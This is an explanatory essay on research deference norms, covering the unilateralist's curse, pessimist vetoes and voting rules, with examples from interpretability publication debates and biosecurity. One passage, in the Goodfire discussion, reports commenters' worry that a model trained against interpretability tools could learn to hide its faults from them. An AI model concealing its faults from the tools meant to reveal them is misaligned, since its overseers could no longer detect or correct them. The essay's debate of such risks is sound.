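# What Deference Norms Cost Research: Chilling Effects, Groupthink and Vetoes by the Most Pessimistic

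## Why would a researcher give way to colleagues who object?

A deference norm is a shared expectation that a researcher will give way to the judgment of colleagues, a majority, an authority or an objector. These norms matter most when people disagree about the sign of a project, meaning whether its overall effect is good or harmful. Two people who disagree only about how useful a project is can both support it. If one thinks it useful and the other thinks it dangerous, either one of them yields or the project goes ahead over an objection.

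Suppose five AI safety researchers have developed a new method for reading the internal workings of a language model. Each has the full draft and could post it online tonight. Developers could use the method to find and remove dangerous behaviour in their models, but also to build more capable models sooner, before anyone knows how to make those models safe. All five want AI to go well, but four think publication would do more harm than good, and the fifth thinks the opposite.

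### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

Researchers have had this argument about interpretability, the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computations to answer these questions. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the AI safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether such findings might increase the capabilities of AI systems faster than they help with alignment, the problem of making those systems pursue the aims people intend. They thought publication was clearly good as long as it did not advance capabilities more than alignment, but admitted that this is hard to predict. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve. They also suspected that the two effects grow together, so the lack of harm up to 2023 might only mean that the tools were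 still too weak to advance either.

The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed. Neel Nanda wanted a large, thriving field and opposed secrecy. Nate Soares wanted a community that shared research freely within itself but kept it from the wider world. In the comments, one person praised Anthropic's "transformer circuits" work, which analyses the computations inside language models, but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". Another replied that publishing it could have a huge benefit by drawing many researchers into good safety work.

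A December 2022 paper known as H3 proposed a language model design that handles long texts with less computation. For a text of length *n*, the computation grows with *n* log *n*, compared with *n*² for the standard attention mechanism. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the H3 paper drew its inspiration from Anthropic's interpretability research. A co-author of the 2023 post replied that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had lasted in state-of-the-art models. Another commenter concluded that interpretability as a whole looked harmful on balance, because capabilities work is easier than alignment and has more people doing it. Both knew about H3, but it could not settle their disagreement, which was about who would use the next result and for what.

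Three years later, researchers still disagree about whether interpretability research does more good than harm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the techniques of mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use". They advise researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, but deny that dual use is a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes using interpretability to guide what models learn during training. In a LessWrong thread, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, some commenters expected a model trained this way to learn to hide its faults from the tools meant to reveal them, while one thought that some version of the approach could make advanced AI safer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on a Stanford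 University website, lists "fundamental improvements" to models as evidence that interpretability is helpful, whereas Hobbhahn and Chan had counted that same effect as the main risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

So the fifth researcher may well be right about the method, but the structure of the situation gives a reason to hesitate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes that structure with a short model. A project has a true value *V\**, which nobody knows. Each of *N* people forms an estimate equal to *V\** plus an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead.

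Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that a person's error is no larger than *x*. When the project is harmful (*V\** below zero), a person mistakes it for a good one only if the error is larger than −*V\**, which has probability 1 − *F*(−*V\**). All *N* people hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

Suppose publishing a draft has a true value of −1, and each researcher's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If researchers publish whenever their estimate is positive, a lone researcher would publish by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is 58% with five researchers and 82% with ten. The five estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. Their average, −0.94, is close to the truth, but the researcher who estimated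 +0.3 still publishes. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

The bias in the model appears only at the level of the group. Nobody is selfish, and no individual's estimate leans towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues compare the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

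The curse is strongest for projects that are mildly harmful. With five people, someone acts 84% of the time when a project's true value is −0.5, but only 11% of the time when it is −2, since few people misjudge by that much. Whether a harm counts as mild depends on the size of the errors. When informed people's estimates vary as widely as they do about interpretability, someone could honestly mistake even a very damaging publication for a good one. If the five have all read the same papers and talked to the same people, their errors will be less independent, and they will behave more like one or two researchers.

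Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were close to the same discovery, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call his disclosure a mistake.

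### The principle of conformity

Their remedy is the principle of conformity. People who act for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act or block alone, until the group as a whole would no longer be expected to do too much or too little. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is to deliberate together. If the five pool their evidence and act on their best joint estimate, their errors largely cancel out. This is often impractical because the people concerned may not know of one another, and sharing the information may itself be the disputed act, as when a researcher circulates a risky method to ask whether it is too risky to circulate. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

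A researcher who cannot consult the others can adjust her estimate instead. The fifth researcher reasons that her decision changes the outcome only if all the others decline. In that case hers is the highest of five estimates, and is probably too high. Experienced bidders lower their bids for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the estimate above which each person should act when the true values of projects also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, so an estimate of +0.3 is well below both. To do the calculation, she must know how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be and that they are following the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people will often be unable to do it.

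The last route changes who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. The group might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. Where no vote is possible, each person can imagine one and act only if the majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule helps. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though the group would be stuck with that person's errors. The 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) summed up this route as "comply in action, defy in thought", a phrase kept in the 2016 article.

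For five people with errors of standard deviation 1, the model gives these chances of publication:

| Rule | If the true value is −1 | If the true value is +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| Pool the evidence and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Act alone only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

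On these assumptions, a majority vote prevents nearly all the harmful publications and loses only about 3% of the good ones. The assumptions are generous, though. They require that voters judge independently and report honestly, and that somebody has already decided who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can be biased towards acting, because people who judged the work harmful may never have acquired the ability to do it. In the example, a researcher who left interpretability because they thought the work harmful does not have the draft and so cannot vote.

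The principle also applies to the person who says no. If publication needed the consent of all five, one refusal would stop it, so the person with the lowest estimate would decide. Bostrom and colleagues treat this pessimist veto as the same problem in reverse. In their view, a would-be blocker should ask what it means to be the most pessimistic person in the group, just as a would-be publisher should ask what it means to be the most optimistic. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

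### Deferring in belief, deferring in action, and deferring to whom

People who tell a colleague to defer may be asking for different things. Suppose the fifth researcher hears that the other four oppose publication. She might defer in belief, lowering her estimate from +0.3 to −0.5 because four competent people disagree with her. Or she might defer in action, holding back the draft even though she still thinks publication would be good.

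The result tonight is the same either way, but the group ends up with different information. If she defers only in action, she can keep arguing, and the others can still learn what she saw in the method. If she defers in belief and reports only her revised figure, her colleagues lose her independent impression, which is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments before adjusting for what others believe. She can avoid this by also giving her original figure.

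It also matters whether she is deferring to a majority or to any objector. In the example four people object, so she would wait under either rule. If four researchers favoured publication and one objected, deferring to the majority would mean publishing, while deferring to any objector would mean withholding the draft. The principle of conformity supports deferring to the majority but gives no general support to deferring to any objector, since one person blocking four is as unilateral as one person publishing against the wishes of four.

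### Where the norms operate

Arrangements for deferring to colleagues are most developed in publication. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while they settled the safety questions together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues cite both as institutions that may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds the controversy that began in 2011 over experiments on H5N1 avian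 influenza as a precedent for restricting what scientists release. In AI safety the arrangements are looser. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers publish low-risk work widely, but first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

Funding works the same way. If any one of several funders can pay for a project, it needs only the most enthusiastic funder's support, but if every member of a panel must approve it, the least enthusiastic member can block it. A norm of deference among funders can therefore make a project more likely to be funded if the lone critic is expected to yield, or less likely if the lone supporter is.

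Researchers may also defer to colleagues before there is anything to publish or fund. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted, argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. The decision then comes at the choice of topic rather than after the draft is finished, and colleagues know much less at that point about what the work would produce. Colleagues may also expect a say in public advocacy, because one researcher who campaigns loudly about the dangers of AI can affect how the public and politicians see all the others.

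At these early stages, a norm can also do damage that is hard to see. A chilling effect occurs when people give up permitted and worthwhile work because they fear objection or punishment. The fifth researcher would be an example if she dropped her next project to avoid another argument. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, occurs when a cohesive group's wish for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. The other four would be an example if they had turned against publication mainly because each could tell that the rest were about to.

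## Why does a right to block give the decision to the most pessimistic person?

Suppose the five researchers change their rule so that all five must agree before anyone publishes the interpretability method. Suppose also that publication would do good, with a true value of +1, and that the researchers' errors are distributed as before. Their estimates might be +2.1, +1.4, +0.9, +0.6 and −0.3. The average, +0.94, is close to the true value, but the researcher who estimated −0.3 blocks publication.

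This is the pessimist veto at work: the lowest estimate decides, so the group stops good projects too often.

### From one person's error to the group's

A person approves the project if its true value *V\** plus their error is above zero, so the error must be larger than −*V\**. If *F*(*x*) is again the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, this happens with probability 1 − *F*(−*V\**). Normal errors are symmetric around zero, so this probability equals *F*(*V\**), which is 0.84 for a project worth +1.

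The project goes ahead only if all *N* people approve. Their errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all approve is

*F*(*V\**)^*N*.

For five people and a project worth +1, the chance that nobody blocks is 0.84^5, or 42%. The chance that somebody blocks is 1 − *F*(*V\**)^*N*. When anyone may act alone, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful draft is 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues describe the blocking cases as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed".

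The problem gets worse as more people have a veto. Among five people, the lowest error averages −1.16, so the most pessimistic estimate of a project worth +1 averages −0.16. Among ten, it averages −0.54. The most pessimistic member of a competent, well-meaning group will therefore typically think this good project is harmful. If ten people each have a veto, they will block it 82% of the time.

As with the unilateralist's curse, the problem is worst for projects whose value is close to zero. Five people block a project worth +0.5 in 84% of cases, but a project worth +2 in only 11%.

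A group can also set the bar somewhere between one approval and five. These are the chances that the project goes ahead:

| Approvals needed out of five | If the true value is +1 | If the true value is −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One (anyone may act) | over 99% | 58% |
| Two | over 99% | 18% |
| Three (majority vote) | 97% | 3% |
| Four | 82% | 0.3% |
| Five (anyone may block) | 42% | 0.01% |

A majority vote does well here because it follows the median estimate, which one extreme opinion can hardly move. It also improves as the group grows, which Bostrom and colleagues connect to Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this eighteenth-century theorem, a larger group's collective judgment is more likely to be right if each person is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

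A veto prevents more harm than a majority vote, but most of the improvement comes from raising the number of approvals required from three to four, which cuts the share of harmful projects published from 3% to 0.3%. Requiring a fifth approval removes nearly all of that last 0.3% but loses another 40% of the good projects. If good and harmful projects are equally common, this final step loses about 150 good projects for each harmful one it prevents. It could still be worthwhile if the harm were large enough.

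### A veto that nobody granted

Few researchers have a formal right to stop a colleague's work, but MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, described how such a right can arise anyway. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He argued that when everyone can veto everyone else's actions and follows their own best guess, the most pessimistic person decides what happens. He called this the "bureaucrat's curse", a name he credited to Nick Beckstead.

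MacAskill thought people in the movement were generally too cautious, and said he had seen something close to this happen. Someone asks for feedback on a plan, one person objects strongly, and "it feels irresponsible to go ahead anyway, even in cases where you should". He was well placed to observe this, but it is only his impression, and he neither names any blocked projects nor estimates how many there were.

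Suppose the fifth researcher in the example can publish without explaining herself to anyone, but she sends the draft to the other four first. Three like it and one thinks it's dangerous. No rule gives the objector a veto. But if the researcher expects people to blame her for ignoring a warning, she will hold the draft back, and the group will in effect have adopted the rule that all five must agree.

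No fixed group of people holds this kind of informal veto, so each extra person a researcher consults is another who might object. If she needs her own approval and that of everyone she asks, a project worth +1 fails 29% of the time when she asks one colleague, 58% when she asks four and 97% when she asks nineteen. The norm therefore most affects the researchers who consult most widely. If someone posts a draft without showing it to anybody first, other people's objections come too late to stop it.

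The objector may not know that their answer decides the matter. They were asked for an opinion and may have assumed that the researcher would weigh it against the others. If they had known, they might have thought harder about whether they were the outlier.

Even a loose norm can have a large effect. Suppose each objection has only a 50% chance of stopping the project. Five people will still stop a project worth +1 in 34% of cases, and ten will stop it in 56%. A majority vote among five people would stop it in 3%.

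MacAskill also gives a reason why people might lean towards stopping. Critics attack organisations that make mistakes, but rarely attack anyone for failing to start an organisation that ought to exist. Similarly, a researcher who publishes over an objection can expect blame if things go wrong, but if she withholds a useful method, hardly anyone will find out what was lost. MacAskill advised following the median view, which would mean publishing when three colleagues approve and one objects.

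### What should the lone objector think?

So far each person has followed only their own estimate. A more careful objector can reason, as a careful publisher would, that her refusal changes the outcome only if everyone else approves. She should therefore estimate the project's value given that she thinks it harmful and everyone else thinks it good.

Before seeing the draft, the researcher who estimated −0.3 might have thought its value equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 1. From her own estimate alone, she would expect a value of about −0.15. If she supposes that four colleagues independently arrived at positive estimates, her expectation rises to about +0.7, so she should let publication go ahead even though her own reading of the draft hasn't changed.

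Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the general rule that when many people could each block a project, they should raise their estimates of its benefit. To find how much, we can reverse the sign of the thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues calculated for people who can act alone. A person with a veto should then use it only if their estimate is below −0.54 in a group of two, or below −1 in a group of four.

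Suppose all five researchers block only when their estimate is below −1. A project worth +1 goes ahead 89% of the time, compared with 42% when they block on any negative estimate. A project worth −1 goes ahead 3% of the time. These results are nearly as good as those of a majority vote.

Her threshold for blocking depends on when her four colleagues approve. If they approve only when their estimates are positive, their approval is strong evidence for the project, and she should block only if her own estimate is below about −3. But if they also approve at estimates of −0.5 or −0.8, their approval is weaker evidence, and she should block more readily. The −1 figure assumes that everyone follows the same policy and knows it, and that good and harmful projects are equally common. In a field where most proposals are harmful, she should block at a less negative estimate.

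An informal norm rarely meets these conditions, since an objector who receives a draft by email may not know who else has it or whether the other recipients usually speak up. She can still apply the main point that a mild worry nobody else shares is weak grounds for blocking.

She can also report the worry without blocking, so that the others learn what she noticed and the decision stays with the group.

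### When everyone discounts their own doubts

Political scientists studying juries found a problem with this advice. Many legal systems require all jurors to agree before convicting someone, to protect the innocent. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that this requirement can fail to protect them if jurors vote strategically. Approving a project under a veto rule has the same structure. Voting for the project corresponds to voting to convict, and approving a harmful project corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

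Suppose five reviewers think a project is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each then receives a private sign that is right 75% of the time, and one reviewer's sign is bad. Her vote matters only if the other four approve. If they approve only on good signs, there are four good signs against her bad one. The odds are then 27 to 1 that the project is good, so she approves it.

But the others can reason in the same way. If everybody approves regardless of what they have seen, the four approvals carry no information. Her bad sign is then the only evidence she has, and she should block. So neither always blocking on a bad sign nor always approving is stable when everyone does it. In the stable outcome, each reviewer who gets a bad sign blocks some of the time and approves the rest.

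*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, applies this argument to cases where anyone can publish a risky paper. It calculates that if there are fifteen researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, one with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. This keeps the chance of a harmful publication from approaching certainty as the group grows, as it would if everyone followed their own impression. The post still rates the result as poor and finds that a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster.

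Reversing the signs in the post's formulas gives the result for a veto. In a group of fifteen, a reviewer with a bad sign blocks about 15% of the time; in a group of five, about 43%. These are the resulting chances that a project goes ahead, with signs that are right 75% of the time:

| Rule and behaviour | Good project | Harmful project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five people, each blocks on any bad sign | 24% | 0.1% |
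| Five people with a veto, reasoning strategically | 57% | 14% |
| Five people, majority vote | 90% | 10% |
| Fifteen people, each blocks on any bad sign | 1% | almost 0% |
| Fifteen people with a veto, reasoning strategically | 57% | 18% |
| Fifteen people, majority vote | 98% | 2% |

Strategic reasoning gets many good projects approved that would otherwise be blocked, but it also lets harmful ones through, and more of them with fifteen reviewers than with five. In both groups, the veto now does worse than a majority vote at approving good projects and at stopping harmful ones. The usual argument for a veto is that preventing harm is worth losing some good projects. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that this trade-off may not exist, since a stricter rule for conviction can sometimes make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

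The size of this effect depends on how finely each person can judge the evidence. In the jury model, a sign is either good or bad, so every bad sign is equally worrying. With graded estimates, reviewers still block when they find something alarming, but not when they have only a slight doubt. That is why five people using a threshold of −1 did much better than the strategic reviewers in the table.

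There is some evidence that people do reason like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six people needed either a majority or unanimity to convict, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The model explained individual behaviour well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately, so the experiment gives weaker support to the particular error rates that the theory derives from this behaviour.

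It also matters whether reviewers can talk to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the unanimity rule by allowing for communication between jurors and for mistrials, which end a trial without a verdict when the jury cannot agree. In a research group, the equivalent of a mistrial would be revising the draft and asking again. But a unanimity rule may not encourage the discussion it depends on. Feddersen, quoted in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), says the rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

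Unanimous approval of a research project can be hard to interpret. Fifteen colleagues may have approved it because none of them saw a problem, or because those who did see one each assumed the others knew better.

### Organisations where everyone must approve

Economists found the same trade-off when they studied how organisations should choose projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared a "hierarchy", where every reviewer in a chain must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where any one of several independent organisations can take it up. A research group whose members must all sign off is a hierarchy, while several funders who can each pay for a project alone form a polyarchy.

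Their basic model has two reviewers, each of whom accepts a given project with probability *p*. A hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*², and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that the two reviewers disagree. So the choice between the systems depends on what should happen to projects that only one reviewer accepts.

Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one. If each of two reviewers accepts 70% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, 42% of good projects will get mixed reviews, compared with 18% of bad ones. Most projects with mixed reviews are therefore good, so one approval should be enough. If the reviewers are more lenient, accepting 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the percentages are reversed, and the organisation should require both approvals. Sah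 and Stiglitz (1985), in the discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found that a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, does better in this balanced case when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

If reviewers' standards are fixed, a larger share of bad projects strengthens the case for a hierarchy. But reviewers may change their standards to suit the system. Each organisation in a polyarchy sets stricter standards because it knows that nobody will check its decision and that others have already rejected some of the projects it sees. Reviewers set looser standards in a hierarchy, where they know that someone else will also review the project.

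This can reverse the conclusion. In an example from Sah and Stiglitz, reviewers choose their own standards and no error exceeds a fixed size. The polyarchy earned more when bad projects outnumbered good ones. When good projects are rare enough, each organisation in the polyarchy sets its standard so high that no bad project can pass, and a good project gets two chances to meet it. In the hierarchy, the best policy has one reviewer pass every good project and the other reject every bad one, so the lenient reviewer's approval adds nothing. The example is a special case, because with normally distributed errors no standard excludes every bad project, but it shows that requiring a second approval may not add a real check.

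Sah and Stiglitz show that, if coordination uses no resources, letting a project go ahead unless somebody vetoes it gives the same outcomes as requiring everybody to accept it. A researcher who circulates a draft with the message "tell me if you see a problem" has therefore set the same standard for going ahead as one who asks for signatures, provided that everyone reads the draft and she treats any objection as final.

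They also note that a hierarchy can reduce the supply of ideas. With fixed standards, a project is less likely to be accepted in a hierarchy, so the organisation must offer larger rewards for accepted projects to get the same effort from the people who propose them. Some people will stop proposing projects, so the organisation loses those ideas as well as the ones it blocks. Later, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) treated the level of consensus as something to choose, weighing the errors of rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones against the cost of more evaluation.

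### What the result assumes

The figures for the five researchers assume that their errors are independent, which gives a project worth +1 a 42% chance of going ahead under a veto. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be 59%. If all five made the same errors, it would be 84% under any of the voting rules. A close-knit group therefore loses fewer good projects to a veto, but only because its extra members add less information.

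The model also assumes that the five share the same values and would agree if they knew all the facts, so they can object only because their estimates differ. But Bostrom and colleagues say that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council presumably reflect differences in national interest, while others may reflect different estimates of the common good. If an objector is defending people whose interests the rest of the group ignores, outvoting her does not correct a mistaken estimate.

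The model also leaves out shared bias. Suppose all five researchers overrate their own method by 1, on top of their individual errors. A publication worth −1 then looks neutral to the average member, and a majority vote approves it half the time. If any member can veto, the group approves it only 3% of the time and still approves 89% of projects worth +1. A group with good reason to suspect that it is too enthusiastic can therefore justify a high bar for approval much more easily.

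Finally, the five are equally competent. Suppose instead that one is an expert whose errors are half as large as everyone else's. If she decided alone, a project worth +1 would go ahead 98% of the time and a project worth −1 only 2% of the time. That is slightly better than a majority vote of five ordinary members, and a good reason to defer to her. Giving everyone a veto makes poor use of her knowledge, because her approval cannot overrule anyone else's refusal. If she and four ordinary members each have a veto, the +1 project goes ahead only 49% of the time. A member whose errors were twice as large as an ordinary member's would alone block it 31% of the time.

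## When should one objection be enough?

Letting any one member veto a project means giving up many good projects to stop a few harmful ones, which is sensible if the harmful ones are bad enough. If an experiment might start a pandemic and could at best produce a useful paper, a group could reasonably give up dozens of such papers to avoid one pandemic, and so let a single doubtful member stop the work. How bad the harm must be to justify a veto depends on how much the group can learn about the project from the other members' approval.

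### Weighing the odds against the stakes

Suppose five people judge whether a project is good or harmful. Each is right 75% of the time, they judge independently and report honestly, and before anyone examines the project the two possibilities are equally likely. Each judge approves 75% of good projects and 25% of harmful ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the project is good by three, and an objection divides them by three. After *a* approvals and *o* objections, the odds that the project is good are

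3^(*a* − *o*) to 1.

Four approvals and one objection give 27 to 1, as before, and five approvals give 243 to 1.

The group should go ahead when these odds are higher than the ratio of the possible harm to the possible benefit. One objection among five should therefore stop a project only if the harm would be more than 27 times the benefit. If it would be more than 243 times, the group should not go ahead even when all five approve, so requiring unanimity is best only when the ratio is between 27 and 243. Between 3 and 27, four approvals should be enough, and when the harm and benefit are roughly equal, a majority should decide.

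The table gives the average result of reviewing 100 proposals, half of them good and half harmful, when each good project that goes ahead is worth 1:

| Approvals needed out of five | Harm equal to benefit | Harm 10 times benefit | Harm 100 times benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three (majority vote) | +40 | −7 | −473 |
| Four | +31 | +24 | −46 |
| Five (anyone may block) | +12 | +11 | +7 |

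A group that uses a veto when the stakes are equal loses 28 compared with a majority vote. If it uses a majority vote when the harm is 100 times the benefit, it loses 480 compared with a veto. This difference is a strong argument for strictness when nobody knows how large the harm could be. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that uncertainty about dangerous biological research is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

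But the argument justifies a veto only when a disaster is likely enough, not whenever someone can imagine one. Suppose the harm is either equal to the benefit or 100 times as large. If the chance of the larger harm is 10%, the average harm is about 11 times the benefit, and the group does best by requiring four approvals. A veto becomes the best rule only when that chance is above 26%.

These thresholds also depend on the number of judges and how reliable they are. With fifteen equally reliable judges, fourteen approvals and one objection give odds of about 1.6 million to 1, so a veto that suits a panel of five would be far too strict for a whole field. If the five judges are right only 60% of the time, four approvals and one objection give odds of just 3.4 to 1, so one objection should stop any project whose possible harm is more than 3.4 times its benefit. The objector is no more reliable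 than the others, but the four approvals are much weaker evidence that the project is safe. The starting odds matter too. If only one proposal in ten is good, unanimity is best for the original panel of five when the harm is between 3 and 27 times the benefit.

### Copied approvals and private evidence

Counting votes can also overstate how much evidence the group has. If the four supporters all copied one person's judgment, the group has only one independent approval and one objection, and the odds fall to even. The objector should then prevail whenever the harm would be larger than the benefit. Objections can be overcounted in the same way, since four people who read the same alarming post may share only one reason to object.

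An objection deserves more weight when it comes from someone who rarely objects to good projects. Suppose the objector, like her colleagues, objects to 75% of harmful projects, but to only 1% of good ones. Her objection then divides the odds that the project is good by 75 instead of 3, which almost cancels the four approvals and leaves odds of about 1.1 to 1. An objection from a colleague who objects to nearly everything barely changes the odds.

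The decision is harder when the objector cannot safely explain her objection. Imagine a biologist who reviews a proposal and notices a simple way to turn its results into a weapon. Describing it would teach her four colleagues how to do it, but if she only says that she objects, they will reasonably treat this as an ordinary objection and outvote her. This is one of the better reasons to let one person stop a project, at least until someone the whole group trusts has examined her evidence.

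Anyone can claim to have evidence too dangerous to share, and secrecy makes an honest mistake harder to find. Lewis and colleagues describe such a mistake in their study of information hazards, the risks of spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. In 2013 researchers reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, called type H, and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, which could have helped someone produce the toxin. The journal agreed because no effective antitoxin was known.

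The decision also limited how many research groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk, and that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm in this case. The researchers chose to withhold the sequence themselves, so this was not a veto. But a group that accepts an objection based on secret evidence runs the same risk of acting on a mistake that outsiders could have corrected.

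### Irreversible harm and the cost of delay

The calculation so far treats a decision to stop as final, but often the choice is between going ahead now and waiting. Suppose one of the five judges objects, and a year of further study would settle who is right but reduce the project's benefit by a tenth. Waiting is then better than going ahead if the harm would be more than 2.7 times the benefit, whereas blocking the project permanently would be justified only at a ratio of 27. But if the study doesn't settle the question, the group loses that tenth of the benefit and faces the same decision again.

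Pausing is most attractive when going ahead is irreversible. A researcher who withholds a paper can publish it next month, but she cannot make people forget it after publication. Bostrom and colleagues point out that acting alone can do harm even when someone can undo the action, because undoing it takes resources and the damage may happen before anyone notices.

Delay can be irreversible too. If a study would help legislators voting on Friday, a month's pause loses the whole benefit, and the threshold returns to 27. A rival can raise the threshold further. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else will cause the same harm anyway, and the project is beneficial only if this group acts first. Blocking the project then prevents half the expected harm but loses all the benefit, so the group should block it only if the harm would be more than 54 times the benefit.

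Withholding a dangerous result can leave well-meaning researchers unaware of the danger. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added an immune-regulating gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some people feared that the same change could help smallpox escape its vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Others thought the paper should never have been published, while some experts credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

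In 2011, a US government advisory board recommended against publishing papers by two research teams that had found that the H5N1 avian influenza virus could become transmissible between mammals. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild strains. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case, because secrecy makes a natural outbreak harder to prevent, even though publishing helps people who would misuse the virus. They describe the arguments on both sides as largely unresolved.

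People can easily exaggerate what a rival will do, as Joseph Rotblat later thought he had done with the German bomb. If every team assumes that the others will go ahead, each has a reason to ignore the objection, even if all would have been willing to wait.

Lewis and colleagues think the case for disclosing the mousepox result should have to meet a higher standard than the case for disclosing the toxin work. They see the type H toxin mainly as a possible terror weapon, whereas a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, and the mousepox result would give an attacker more of what they needed. They are making the stakes calculation without numbers, and they reach different answers for two pieces of research that both sound alarming.

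They also advise people to look for hazards before the work begins. Once a paper is ready to appear, a loud public objection may draw attention to the dangerous part and show attackers which methods experts fear most. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes this happening after researchers assembled the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published their methods. The resulting press coverage spelled out the implications, which spread the hazardous information further. An early, private objection avoids this problem, and if it turns out to be right, researchers can stop before they have spent years on the work.

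### The warning against mirror bacteria

Biologists had a chance to object to mirror bacteria early. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

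In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many predators might be unable to digest them, and they could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

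They did not expect safeguards to solve the problem. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could then engineer a version that doesn't need it. They also doubted that anyone could spread countermeasures widely enough to protect whole ecosystems. As for the benefits, mirror bacteria might help manufacture useful mirror molecules, but there are other ways to make those.

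If these fears are even partly right, the possible harm is far more than 243 times the benefit, so in the model with five judges, even unanimous approval would not justify making a mirror bacterium. Waiting would also do little harm, since the benefits are modest and the ability to create one is probably at least a decade away.

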